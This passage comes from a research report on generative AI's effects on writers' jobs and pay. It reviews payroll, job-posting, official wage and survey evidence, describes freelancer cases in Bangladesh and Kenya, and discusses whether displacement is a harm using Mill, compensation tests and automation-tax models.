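Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

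Across all ages, the researchers found no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Young workers fell behind in employment because firms hired fewer of them. Departures also fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so mass dismissals cannot explain the gap. This fits the second route to lost work, in which employers leave vacancies unfilled.

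Pay did not fall in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and starting salaries for young workers. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions, so employers could have cut those instead.

None of the published results show writers, editors or reporters separately. They are not among the 50 largest occupations in the most exposed fifth, though public relations specialists are, as is a combined group of market research analysts and marketing specialists. The researchers also repeated the analysis without technology firms, excluding industry codes that cover the whole information sector, including newspapers and magazines. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers shrank only from 19 to 17 percentage points, so the finding would be much the same without any publishers in the data. It applies to writers only if publishers and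 marketing departments treat beginners as other employers of office workers do, which is plausible but untested.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. The most serious rival explanation is education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved from 18 to 9 percentage points in their main sample for this test. In a second sample, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. But AI may also be one reason graduates are struggling, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, this comparison removes part of AI's effect.

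The ADP payroll sample also overstates the gap nationally. For 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not significantly different from zero. In professional, information and financial services, which include publishing and advertising, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The payroll data are therefore probably fairly accurate for the industries that employ most writers.

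### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. The longer payroll series, which begins in 2018, helps explain this early rise. During the pandemic, employment of young people grew faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and by mid-2020 the relative gain had reached about 13 percentage points. Their relative employment then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had returned the most exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

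A decline started before ChatGPT, but a return to normal should have ended once normal levels were reached, and this decline continued for more than three years. Higher interest rates are also an incomplete explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and this barely changed the result. That test is less convincing than the timing, because the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

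The two studies also cover different people. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims, which graduates who have never had a job usually can't file. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations could therefore level off after ChatGPT even as young people found it harder to enter those occupations.

Remote work, which makes beginners harder to train, and the disruption of schooling during the pandemic remain possible explanations for the fall in hiring. The Danish result gives further reason to doubt AI's role, since young workers' share of jobs fell no faster where employers had embraced chatbots. AI probably accounts for some of the fall, but no study has yet shown how much, either for writers or for workers in general.

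### Advertisements for newsroom jobs

Job advertisements show publishers' plans more directly. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) matched 30 newspaper websites to job postings collected by the data company Revelio Labs, focusing on the period from ChatGPT's launch to May 2024. Postings for editorial and content-production jobs did not drop suddenly after the launch, and their share of the publishers' total postings rose.

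A rising editorial share of job postings doesn't necessarily mean more editorial jobs. Suppose a publisher advertises 100 posts one year, 30 of them editorial, and 50 the next, 20 of them editorial. The editorial share rises from 30% to 40%, but editorial vacancies fall by a third. The rising share does still count against the idea that publishers singled out their newsrooms for cuts as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

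Job advertisements also don't measure departures. If a newspaper dismisses ten reporters and advertises for five, its number of vacancies may look healthy even though its newsroom has shrunk. The 30 sites were large, with a median of 3.6 million visits a day, whereas the audit of US newspapers found the most AI-generated text at small ones.

Zhao and Berman ended their analysis in May 2024 so that Google's AI summaries would not distort it. Visits from search engines to these newspapers were broadly stable until then and fell afterwards. The study therefore covers hiring decisions that publishers made before AI search had done most of its damage to their income.

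Zhao and Berman also found no sign that newspapers sped up their production of text or articles. Newspapers instead added interactive features, which grew by 68% relative to retail websites. If cheaper writing had made publishers want much more of it, the number of article pages should have grown faster. This suggests that the productivity effect was weak in newspapers during those 18 months. It may have been too early to see the effect, though, because few publishers had software that could produce usable articles in bulk, and by 2026 McClatchy's executives were asking for more stories.

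Commercial counts of job advertisements look much worse. The data company Bloomberry, for example, reported a 28% fall in advertisements for writers in 2025, but this is weak evidence of lost jobs. Employers may advertise one vacancy on several sites, or fill a post without advertising it, so the number of advertisements can change while hiring doesn't. The totals also depend on which sites the data company collects from and how it sorts job titles. If an employer now calls its content writer a "content strategist", the job drops out of the count of writing jobs even though someone still does it.

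Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that when generative AI makes job postings easier to write, employers post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Advertisements would then overstate hiring, so they can understate job losses as well as exaggerate them. A 28% fall is large enough to take seriously as a warning, but there is no comparison group to separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for office jobs.

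### Official pay and job counts

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes median pay for each occupation every year. The last two columns of this table show those figures adjusted for consumer price inflation.

| | May 2019 | May 2022 | May 2025 | Real change since 2019 | Real change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters and journalists | $46,270 | $55,960 | $62,200 | +7% | +1% |
| Editors | $61,370 | $73,080 | $77,920 | +1% | −3% |
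| Writers and authors | $63,200 | $73,150 | $76,910 | −3% | −4% |
| All occupations | $39,810 | $46,310 | $50,980 | +2% | 0% |

Since the last survey before ChatGPT, writers' median pay has fallen about 4% behind prices, while the median for all workers has kept up. A crude difference-in-differences estimate therefore puts writers' loss at 4%, or about $3,500 a year. Little of this should be attributed to AI. Reporters' pay did slightly better than the average worker's over the same period, despite the layoffs. The 2022 starting point may also have been unusually high, since median pay for editors jumped 15% between May 2021 and May 2022, far more than their actual raises are likely to have been.

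Median pay can also rise because the lowest-paid people are no longer in the workforce being measured, just as average fees on a platform can rise when the cheapest jobs disappear. If publishers have cut back on beginners as other US employers have, the official figures make pay look better than it is for someone trying to start a career.

The job counts also show no collapse. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 52,000 jobs for reporters and news analysts in 2019 and 49,300 in 2024, a fall of about 5% that continues a much older trend. Jobs for writers and authors rose from about 131,000 in 2019 to 140,300 in 2025. Most writers and authors are self-employed, though, and a freelancer whose work has halved still counts as one job. The Bureau also designs these counts as a starting point for its projections, not for comparison over time, so small changes mean little.

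The pay figures also lag behind changes in pay. Each year's estimate pools surveys from the previous three years, so the May 2025 estimate includes employers' answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

### Why freelancers can lose work while payrolls hold steady

The platform studies found substantial losses for freelance writers within months of ChatGPT's launch, which seems to conflict with two years of flat earnings in Denmark. The simplest explanation is that employers cut freelance work first. Suppose a magazine spends $500,000 a year on staff writers and $100,000 on freelancers, and a language model lets it produce the same pages for $60,000 less. Dismissing a staff writer means severance pay or a union dispute, whereas the magazine can cut freelance spending just by commissioning fewer articles. If the whole saving comes out of the freelance budget, freelancers lose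 60% of their income from the magazine and the staff payroll stays the same.

Staff may even be busier as a result. An employee with a chatbot can take on the newsletter that a freelancer used to write, and 85% of the Danish users who saved time said they spent it on other work tasks. Payroll records would show the same employee working the same hours for the same salary, and the only evidence of displacement would be that the freelancer had stopped invoicing for the newsletter.

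The two kinds of data also cover different types of writing. Platform jobs are mostly short and standardised, whereas staff reporters attend meetings, phone sources and answer for their mistakes, little of which chatbots could do in 2024.

Neither payroll study covers freelancers. The Danish records include only employees, and the main ADP sample also excludes part-time staff. Because 65% of US writers and authors are self-employed, even complete payroll data would cover only about a third of the occupation. For staff writers up to 2024, the evidence makes large average losses unlikely but does not rule out moderate ones. It does not reduce confidence in the platform results, because those concern different workers.

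### What records from 2024 can say about 2026

Pay records that end in December 2024 cover a period when most people used chatbots only occasionally. In Danish workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 7% of workers used one every day. Even where the employer encouraged chatbots, provided one and trained people to use it, the figure was 28%. McClatchy first gave its newsrooms software that rewrites articles in early 2026, and Decrypt's AI byline first appeared in March of that year.

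In American payroll data, the gap in employment growth between the young workers most and least exposed to AI was about 13 percentage points in 2024 and about 20 by mid-2026. A study whose data ended in 2024 would have missed more than a third of the mid-2026 gap.

Losses among experienced staff could follow a similar course, with nothing visible for two years and then a rapid fall once software can do more of the job. They may also never appear, if most of a staff writer's work turns out to need a person. The Danish results cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The ADP records to June 2026 still show no gap for experienced workers in exposed occupations as a whole. This is the best current evidence against a sudden collapse, but the records do not identify writers. The official pay survey does identify them, but with a delay. Its May 2027 estimates are the first that could reflect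 McClatchy's layoffs of reporters in September 2026.

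## What becomes of writers who lose work, and of those who keep it?

Payroll records can show that an employer has stopped hiring, but not what happens to the people it would otherwise have hired. No study appears to have followed displaced writers for several years and compared their incomes with those of writers who kept their work. The closest evidence is about employees in other occupations, most of whom lost their jobs long before ChatGPT existed.

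### What displaced employees lose

The classic estimate of what workers lose when they are displaced comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which linked the earnings histories of workers in Pennsylvania to information about their employers. In the long term, people who left a struggling firm after years there earned an average of 25% a year less than they otherwise would have. Their earnings had begun to fall before they left, and those who found jobs at similar firms still lost a lot.

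*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Five years later, they earned 16% less than comparable workers who had kept their jobs, mainly because their hourly pay had dropped and was slow to recover. For a US reporter on the median salary of $62,200, a 16% loss would be about $10,000 a year.

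Those figures may be a fair guide for long-serving reporters at McClatchy, but they fit a freelance content writer badly. A freelancer has no seniority pay to lose, and losing one client out of five does less harm than losing a job. But Lachowska and colleagues attribute only 17% of the loss to the higher pay that some employers give all their staff. Without that part, a 16% loss would still be about 13%. Some of the rest may reflect the value of knowing one employer's work well, which a freelancer who has written for the same trade magazine for ten years can also lose.

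Freelancers are worse off in other ways. The employees in both studies could look for firms that still needed their skills, whereas a content writer's clients all got access to ChatGPT in the same month. The estimates also cover only earnings, so they omit severance pay and unemployment benefits, which freelancers rarely get.

A fall in earnings may be a poor measure of harm for the lowest-paid freelancers. Among British journalists who mainly freelance, median earnings were already below the minimum wage for a 35-hour week. One who ran out of commissions and took a job in a shop might therefore earn more, and a study of earnings would show them as better off.

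### What writers report

Writers report lost income in surveys, but the results depend heavily on who chooses to answer. Some of the most detailed figures come from Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), which surveyed 1,190 working writers and editors in the summer of 2025 (date from Publishers Weekly's *New report examines writers attitudes toward AI*, 2025). Of the 806 who were freelancers or worked in agencies of ten people or fewer, 45% said AI had reduced demand for their work and 40% said it had reduced their income, while 7% said their income had risen. In larger organisations, only 10% said their employer had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the others more productive. This is consistent with the idea that businesses cut freelance work first.

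Writers' associations and newsletters passed the survey on to their members and readers, so the response rate can't be calculated. Writers who have just lost a client to a chatbot have more reason than most to answer a survey about AI. If they were twice as likely to respond as other writers, a true share of 25% would appear in the results as 40%.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Writers who have left the profession are unlikely to see a survey like this. The respondents' median income was $91,200, well above the official median for salaried writers, so the survey probably reached few people who sell blog posts at a few cents a word. The next round, Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), begins by asking whether the respondent typically works ten or more hours a week. If answering no ends the questionnaire, the writers who have lost the most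 work won't be able to report it. Gotham plans to publish the results in early 2027.

The Australian PR platform Medianet reports in *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* (2026) that 22% of 803 journalists said they had lost work to generative AI in 2025 or knew someone who had, up from 16% in 2024 and 12% in 2023. The increase is more informative than the level, because several journalists can report the same person's loss. If each journalist knew 20 others and losses fell at random, 22% would say yes when only about 1.2% had lost work.

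The most alarming figure is that 86% of authors surveyed for the report *Brave New World?* said AI had already reduced their earnings, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. creative industries call for an AI regulatory framework*. It is also the hardest figure to use, because the Society of Authors and other British groups published the report to campaign for regulation. Creative Boom's article *Brave New World?* describes evidence from more than 10,000 people, but that total includes musicians, photographers and performers.

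Some of the report's figures also look old. It reports that 36% of translators and 26% of illustrators have lost commissions, the same shares as in a January 2024 survey described in the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The Society of Authors received 787 responses to that survey from its 12,500 members and other authors, a response rate of at most 6%.

Two further surveys cover published novelists (University of Cambridge, *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*) and British commercial writers (ProCopywriters, *Copywriter Survey 2026*, 2026).

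| Survey | Period | Answers | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Authors | January 2024 | 787 UK authors, translators and illustrators | 6% at most | 36% of translators had lost work to AI |
| Gotham Ghostwriters | Summer 2025 | 806 freelancers and small-agency workers | Unknown | 40% said AI had cut their income |
| University of Cambridge | 2025 | 258 UK novelists | Unknown | 39% said AI had cut their income |
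| Medianet | January 2026 | 803 Australian journalists | Unknown | 22% had lost work to AI or knew someone who had |
| ProCopywriters | February 2026 | 573 UK copywriters | Unknown | 35% had to use AI for their work |

Low pay alone is not evidence of displacement. *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000* (Novak and Byers, 2026) reports data from the National Writers Union, which represents American freelancers. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so an unchanged fee buys little more than half as much, and most of that decline came before ChatGPT. The British survey behind the 10p-a-word figure, run by Sheffield Hallam University in late 2024 and early 2025, also found that 73% of freelance journalists were unhappy with their earnings. But almost eight in ten planned to stay freelance, according to Tobitt.

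### From writing to correcting

Writers who keep their clients may find that the job has changed. The technology journalist Brian Merchant collected accounts from 12 copywriters for his series *AI Killed My Job*. *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025) quotes one who had looked forward to a full career and to creating jobs for other people. Reduced to editing AI output, the copywriter was "still working through issues of self-worth". Merchant was looking for people whose jobs AI had killed, so the accounts can't show how common this is, but they describe a loss of standing that earnings data would miss.

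*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that freelancers who correct machine-written text also become less skilled ("deskilling") because they get less practice at writing. This August 2026 position paper has no measurements of its own and draws partly on an unfinished interview study. Freelancers in that study said that clients generate a text themselves, find that it reads like machine writing, and then hire someone to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. Rajpal expects better models to take over the correcting too, which would leave these writers without their old skill or a new one to replace it.

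That prediction is plausible, but Rajpal has not tested whether people who edit generated drafts become worse writers. The evidence on pay is better, because translators went through the same change earlier. Agencies pay them less to correct a machine translation than to translate from scratch, although finding a mistake in fluent text can take more care.

Suppose a client used to pay $100 for an article that took four hours, and now offers $40 to fix a generated draft. The writer's pay rises from $25 to $40 an hour if the draft needs one hour of work, but falls to $16 an hour if it needs two and a half. The writer has to accept the fee before knowing how many invented facts the draft contains. Errors were common in the generated articles that US newspapers published, so skipping the fact-checking is risky.

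Many writers can't refuse to use AI. Clients, colleagues or employers require 35% of copywriters to use it, nearly double the share in 2025. Almost three in ten pieces of finished copy now contain generated text when they reach the client, according to ProCopywriters' *Seeking Commenters for the 2026 Survey Report* (2026). In the Gotham survey, 37% of the most advanced AI users said that managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time. Former Clickout staff said the company wanted writers to train their own replacements.

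Writers who avoid AI could still lose money if a client suspects them of using it. Rajpal cites research in which people paid workers less for AI-assisted output of the same quality. Detection software also makes mistakes. At the 0.10% false-alarm rate that Russell and colleagues measured for Pangram, a writer who delivers 200 articles a year has an 18% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged, assuming the errors are independent. At a 1% rate, the chance is 87%.

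### Freelancers in Bangladesh

Using AI may help each freelancer keep up while making the work less valuable for all of them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) calls this the "adoption bind". Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 thought it mainly threatened others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks or freelancers in another field.

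Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing, said that clients sometimes offered less than she asked. When she asked why, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can use that argument to bargain down her fee even if they don't use AI or are wrong about what it can do.

In an invented example of how the bind could work, AI halves the time an article takes and competition eventually halves the fee.

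| Who uses AI | Hours per article | Fee | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | $100 | $25 |
| One writer only | 2 | $100 | $50 for that writer |
| Every writer | 2 | $50 | $25 |
| Every writer except one | 4 | $50 | $12.50 for the one who refuses |

Each writer does better by using AI, whatever the others do. Once everyone uses it, hourly pay returns to $25 and each writer must sell twice as many articles to earn the same income. If clients do not want that many articles, some writers will run out of work.

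The interviews illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that using AI had lowered their own. Four of the nine who worked mainly in marketing and writing said AI was replacing work. Hasan found the 30 participants through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 were students. All had an active profile on a platform, so the sample excluded people who had already given up. Hasan coded the answers alone, after a language model had made a first attempt.

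### Kenya's essay writers

About 70% of Kenya's online freelancers offer writing or translation, according to a 2023 article from the news site Rest of World that Downes quotes. Some write essays for students in the United States and Europe. Zhu (2024) reports in *How is AI affecting freelance jobs?* that demand for these writers and their pay both fell sharply within months of ChatGPT's launch. One writer's earnings fell to between $500 and $800 a month, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads, which cites the same Rest of World article.

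Some of the lost work came back. Langat, a mathematics graduate who usually charged $200 to $300 a month per student, told reporters that his income had dropped sharply at the start of 2023 because "everyone had rushed to use the AI tools". He said work had picked up again by May because some lecturers could recognise generated essays. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023) also quotes a student in Wisconsin who went back to African writers after a professor returned his AI-written essay. This recovery depended on the weaknesses of 2023 chatbots, so it may not have lasted as chatbots improved.

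This work helped students cheat, which weakens the writers' claim to keep the income from it. BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* says the rest of the world calls cheating what the writers call academic writing. Universities have no reason to want the trade back, and these essays shouldn't be counted alongside lost newspaper commissions without noting that they were used to cheat. But a student who replaces a Kenyan writer with a chatbot is still cheating, and the writers still had to live without the income. Langat had turned to essays after failing to find work as a statistician or teacher.

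### Writers who earn more

Some writers have gained from AI. In the Gotham survey, 25% of the most advanced AI users who freelanced or worked in small agencies said AI had raised their income, compared with 1% of nonusers. But a larger share of those advanced users, 31%, said it had lowered their income.

Among the writing professionals surveyed, advanced AI users had a median income of $120,100, 64% more than the $73,400 for nonusers. AI may not have caused that gap. Content marketing writers were the most likely to be advanced users, while journalists and copy editors were the least likely, so the two groups differ in their mix of professions. Income also didn't rise steadily with use. People who used AI occasionally earned a median of $101,200, slightly more than people who used it regularly but in basic ways.

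British copywriters' rates also look healthy, but a rising day rate doesn't guarantee a good income if clients buy fewer days. The median freelance day rate was £440 in February 2026, up 10% in two years, which ProCopywriters attributes to clients paying more for strategy. Freelancers' median income was £33,000, compared with £48,000 for in-house copywriters. A freelancer charging £440 a day would bill £33,000 in 75 days, although the median rate and median income may describe different people, and some freelancers work part-time. Only 5% of employed copywriters were considering going freelance, a sharp drop from earlier surveys.

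The best early evidence that AI helps writers came from an experiment by Noy and Zhang, published in 2023. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let half use ChatGPT. Hasan cites the main findings that ChatGPT cut the time taken by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. Weaker writers gained the most, which narrowed the gap with better writers.

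That helps weak writers who already have jobs, but good freelance writers may be worse off if clients stop paying extra for skill. The experiment could not test this because the researchers supplied the tasks and nobody had to find a client.

### Who bears the loss

AI helps weaker writers, but it has not made it easier to start a career. US employers have cut back on hiring beginners for jobs exposed to AI, while experienced staff have kept their jobs. On Upwork, a strong reputation did not protect freelancers from losing work. Beginners probably still lose more over a lifetime than established writers, because many writers learned the trade and found their first clients through the short, simple jobs that clients now give to chatbots.

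The loss also reaches countries with few other openings for educated workers. Eighteen of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers supported their families fully or in part. In Russia, researchers at the Higher School of Economics found that activity fell among freelancers who work with text, with no comparable fall in marketing or programming, according to an Izvestia article, *Злоба пера* (Ионина, 2026). A dollar of lost income usually matters more in Dhaka or Nairobi than in New York. But the available surveys mostly cover writers in rich, English-speaking countries, so nobody can say how the total loss is split between rich and poor countries.

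Writers of short, routine text have lost most clearly, but writers known for other work can be hurt too. Some of the novelists who reported lower incomes in the Cambridge survey had lost the other jobs that paid for their time to write fiction. Novelists may also face direct competition from books that use AI. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a study of books released between January 2023 and March 2026, in which revenue per book fell in most genres. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only about 11% of revenue. Most sold very few copies, but some took top sales ranks from books without AI text.

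## Is losing writing work to a machine a harm, or an ordinary cost of progress?

Suppose a content writer earned $30,000 a year until her clients started using chatbots, and now earns $18,000. She is worse off, but people who call this a harm often mean something more, such as that society as a whole has lost or that somebody has wronged the writer and owes her something. Studies of lost work and pay are mainly evidence about whether writers are worse off, so the claims about society and wrongdoing need separate arguments.

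Any of these claims can be true without the others. Kenyan essay writers lost income when students started using ChatGPT, but no student wronged them by no longer paying for essays. Ben Touati had good reason to complain when AI-written articles kept appearing under his name at Clickout Media, whether or not they cost him any money. And if a newspaper's only city hall reporter leaves for a better job in public relations and AI-generated text replaces her articles, the town may be worse off even though she is better off.

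### What counts as a harm

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as the invasion of an interest. Bad luck or a natural disaster can block a person's interests, but on his account only human beings can invade them. An earthquake therefore harms people in the everyday sense but not in the usual legal sense. Displacement is harder to classify because a client chooses to stop commissioning articles, and it is debatable whether that choice invades the writer's interests or merely stops serving them.

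The definition of harm matters because liberals commonly treat harm to others as a reason for the law to step in. If every lost customer counted as a harm, there would be a reason to restrict almost any trade. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, call the difficulty of deciding what this principle covers a "scope problem".

Weidinger and colleagues (2021) used "harm" broadly in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Writing a year before ChatGPT, they listed lost jobs and damage to "creative economies" among the harms that language models might cause. They classed both as anticipated risks that needed further analysis, and environmental damage as already observed. They thought widespread unemployment fairly unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more about people ending up in narrow, badly paid roles, such as checking a model's output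 for errors. Some copywriters now describe their work in similar terms, and losses on freelance platforms have since been observed. But calling something a harm in this broad sense doesn't imply that anyone acted wrongly. Weidinger and colleagues also noted that imitating creative work cheaply could bring large social benefits.

### Losing in a fair market

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against a right to protection from competition in chapter V of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that damage to others is necessary to justify interfering with a person's conduct, but not always sufficient. People who succeed in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gain from others' wasted effort and disappointment, he wrote, but "society admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared that suffering. He made an exception for people who win by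 fraud, treachery or force.

Mill was writing about competition between people, but his reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a chatbot. If the furniture shop's marketing assistant learned to write good product descriptions, the shop could stop hiring a freelancer without wronging her, because she had a reasonable hope of more work but no right to it. It is hard to see why replacing her with software would be worse.

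Some of the documented cases may fall under his exception. Videogamer published casino articles under an apparently invented name, G/O Media's unions accuse its executives of breaking promises about AI, and former Videogamer staff say the company still owes them money. If these accounts are right, the writers can complain of deception, broken promises and unpaid wages. These complaints are narrower than a complaint about displacement, because a publisher could label its generated articles honestly, keep its promises, pay its debts and still dismiss every writer.

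Mill's defence of competition depends on its results. He said it was better "for the general interest of mankind" that people pursue their aims undeterred by the losses of their rivals. Anyone who uses his argument therefore needs reason to think that society gains overall. Mill also conceded that conflicts of interest often arise from bad social institutions. So a displaced writer with no claim against the publisher might still have a good argument for changing the institutions that leave her without an income.

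### Why economists often leave the writer's loss out

Economists treat the income writers lose to machines differently from the damage caused by pollution. When factory smoke ruins a neighbour's crops, nobody gains what the neighbour loses. But when a writer has to cut her fee from $100 to $60 because clients now have an alternative, she loses $40 and the client gains $40. Her loss is a pecuniary externality, a loss that one person's choice causes another only by changing prices or demand. It doesn't reduce what the economy can produce.

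The same reasoning applies when the writer loses the job entirely. Suppose an article costs $100 and takes four hours, and generating and checking a substitute costs $15. The client saves $85. The writer loses the $100 fee but gets four hours back. Let *v* be what those hours are worth to her in other work or free time, and *q* the amount by which readers are worse off with the generated article. The gain to everyone combined is:

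(100 − 15) − (100 − *v*) − *q* = *v* − 15 − *q*

The writer's old fee does not affect society's overall gain or loss, because the buyer saves the same amount that she loses. If she can earn $60 elsewhere in those four hours and readers notice no difference, replacing her leaves society $45 better off, although she is $40 worse off. If she can find no other use for the time, society is $15 worse off. The result depends on what she can do next and on what the new article is worth to readers.

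### Could the winners pay the losers?

Economists often judge such changes by a compensation test, which dates from work by Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks in 1939. A change passes if those who gain could repay those who lose and still be better off. In an invented example, a group of publishers stops using 100 content writers, who each earned $30,000 a year from the work, or $3 million in total. The writers find other work at $18,000, so together they lose $1.2 million a year. The publishers spend $600,000 on software and checking, which leaves them a saving of $2.4 million. Readers get more articles, worth $300,000 to them. The other columns of the table each change one assumption.

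| $ million in one year | Writers find other work | More errors in the articles | Writers find no work | Software and checking cost $2.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | −1.2 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Publishers | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| Readers | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | **+1.5** | **+0.3** | **−0.3** | **−0.6** |

When writers find other work, the publishers could pay each of them the full $12,000 and still be well ahead. In the last column, each publisher has a reason to adopt the software because it saves a little money, but the writers lose four times as much as the publishers gain.

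The obvious complaint about the test is that passing it doesn't require anyone to compensate the writers. In the first column, society is $1.5 million richer whether or not the writers receive any of it. The test counts that as an improvement even if a writer can't cover her rent.

Defenders of the test reasonably reply that the same person loses from some changes and gains from many others. Writers buy cheaper clothes because machines replaced weavers, and they use translation software that took work from translators. If society had stopped every change that left somebody worse off, nearly everyone would be poorer today, including writers. But this argument is strongest when losses are small and widely spread. A writer who loses $12,000 a year would need 240 other changes worth $50 a year each to break even, and she may retire before that many happen.

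A publisher might add that it did not design the tax and benefit system. That is a fair answer to the charge that it wronged its writers, but it does much less to justify leaving them without help, because a government could tax the $2.4 million that the publishers in the first column have.

### Is badly paid content work worth keeping?

Some people would say that the world loses little when a machine takes over a job like writing 500 sofa descriptions at a few cents a word. The work is dull, and its low price suggests clients never valued it much. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) worry about AI's effects on workers, but they say automation is neither immoral nor undesirable in itself. It has made tasks that once took expertise, such as measuring blood sugar, cheap and easy for millions of people.

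Losing dull, badly paid writing work can still be a harm, because people usually take such work when it beats their other options, and losing it doesn't give them a better one. Langat, the Kenyan mathematics graduate, turned to writing essays after failing to find work as a statistician or teacher. Short, routine writing jobs also train beginners and subsidise novelists.

A better version of the argument would measure the loss by the gap between the lost job and the writer's next best one. That gap is small for a British freelancer who could earn as much in a shop, and much larger for someone with the same low income in a city where educated people can't find work. Low pay is therefore poor evidence of how much a writer has lost unless we also know the writer's alternatives.

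Writers' low pay might also be a reason to give their losses more weight, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If losing a given percentage of income is equally bad for everybody, a dollar matters three times as much to a writer on $30,000 as to a shareholder or reader on $90,000. The writers' loss of $1.2 million in the first column of the table would then count as $3.6 million, against gains of $2.7 million, so the change would make things worse overall. Losses and gains would be equal if a writer's dollar counted 2.25 times as much as other people's.

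Defenders of automation can reply that this is an argument for giving the writers money, and they are largely right. Paying the writers $1.2 million would still leave $1.5 million for everyone else, while keeping the old jobs would produce no gain to share. The weighting can also favour automation, because the people who gain are not always rich. A café owner who now writes her own advertisements with a chatbot may be worse off than a salaried copywriter. The weighting strengthens the case of low-paid freelancers most, and only if the money is unlikely to reach them another way.

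### Writers who cannot borrow

The compensation test adds up money over time, so a bad year followed by many good ones barely affects the result, though that year may affect the writer a great deal. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show how such temporary losses can make automation too fast even when judged only on efficiency.

Suppose a displaced writer earns $10,000 this year while she looks for clients in another field, and expects $25,000 next year. She can't borrow against next year's income because no bank will lend to a freelancer who has just lost her clients. If a given percentage change in spending matters equally to her at any level, an extra dollar now is worth as much to her as an extra $2.50 next year. For a publisher that can borrow at 5%, a dollar now is worth only $1.05 next year. If the publisher waited a year before automating, it would lose some savings,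 but the writer would have income when she needed it most. The publisher ignores that benefit when it decides when to automate.

This is still a pecuniary externality, because the publisher affects the writer only through demand for her work. Economists can usually ignore such effects when everyone can borrow and insure freely, but Beraja and Zorzi show that they can't when displaced workers have run out of money and nobody will lend to them.

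Beraja and Zorzi's model uses US data on how wages in different occupations have changed since 1980. Without intervention, half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years. The best policy in the model stretches this to 22 years by taxing investment in automation at about 5% at first and 7% after a decade, then lowering the tax to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose jobs machines take over gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. Their 2022 draft put the overall gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on how they set up the model.

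It isn't clear how well the argument fits writers. The model includes unemployment benefits, which most freelancers can't claim, so freelancers may run out of money sooner than the workers it describes, which would strengthen the case. But the model describes a change that takes decades, whereas advertised writing jobs on one platform fell by about 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. A tax that peaks after ten years would not have helped those writers.

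Critics can also ask why a government should slow down a useful technology when the problem is that writers can't get a loan. Beraja and Zorzi agree that giving money to displaced workers would work better in principle, if it removed the borrowing problem completely, but they doubt that governments can do this. Wage supplements that matched the benefit of the tax would cost about $20,000 for the average displaced worker. Their argument is therefore a reason to slow automation only where a government can't or won't support people through the change.

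### Machines that save little

Replacing people can also reduce the demand for labour while adding little to what the economy produces. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives an example of such a "so-so" technology, automated customer service, which replaced staff with something most people consider worse.

On their account, the productivity gain depends on how much an employer saves by replacing a worker, so replacing a low-paid worker yields only a small gain. If a generated article costs $15 including checking, replacing a $100 article saves $85, while replacing a $20 article saves only $5. Low pay makes the loss of content work seem minor, but it also means society gains less from automating it.

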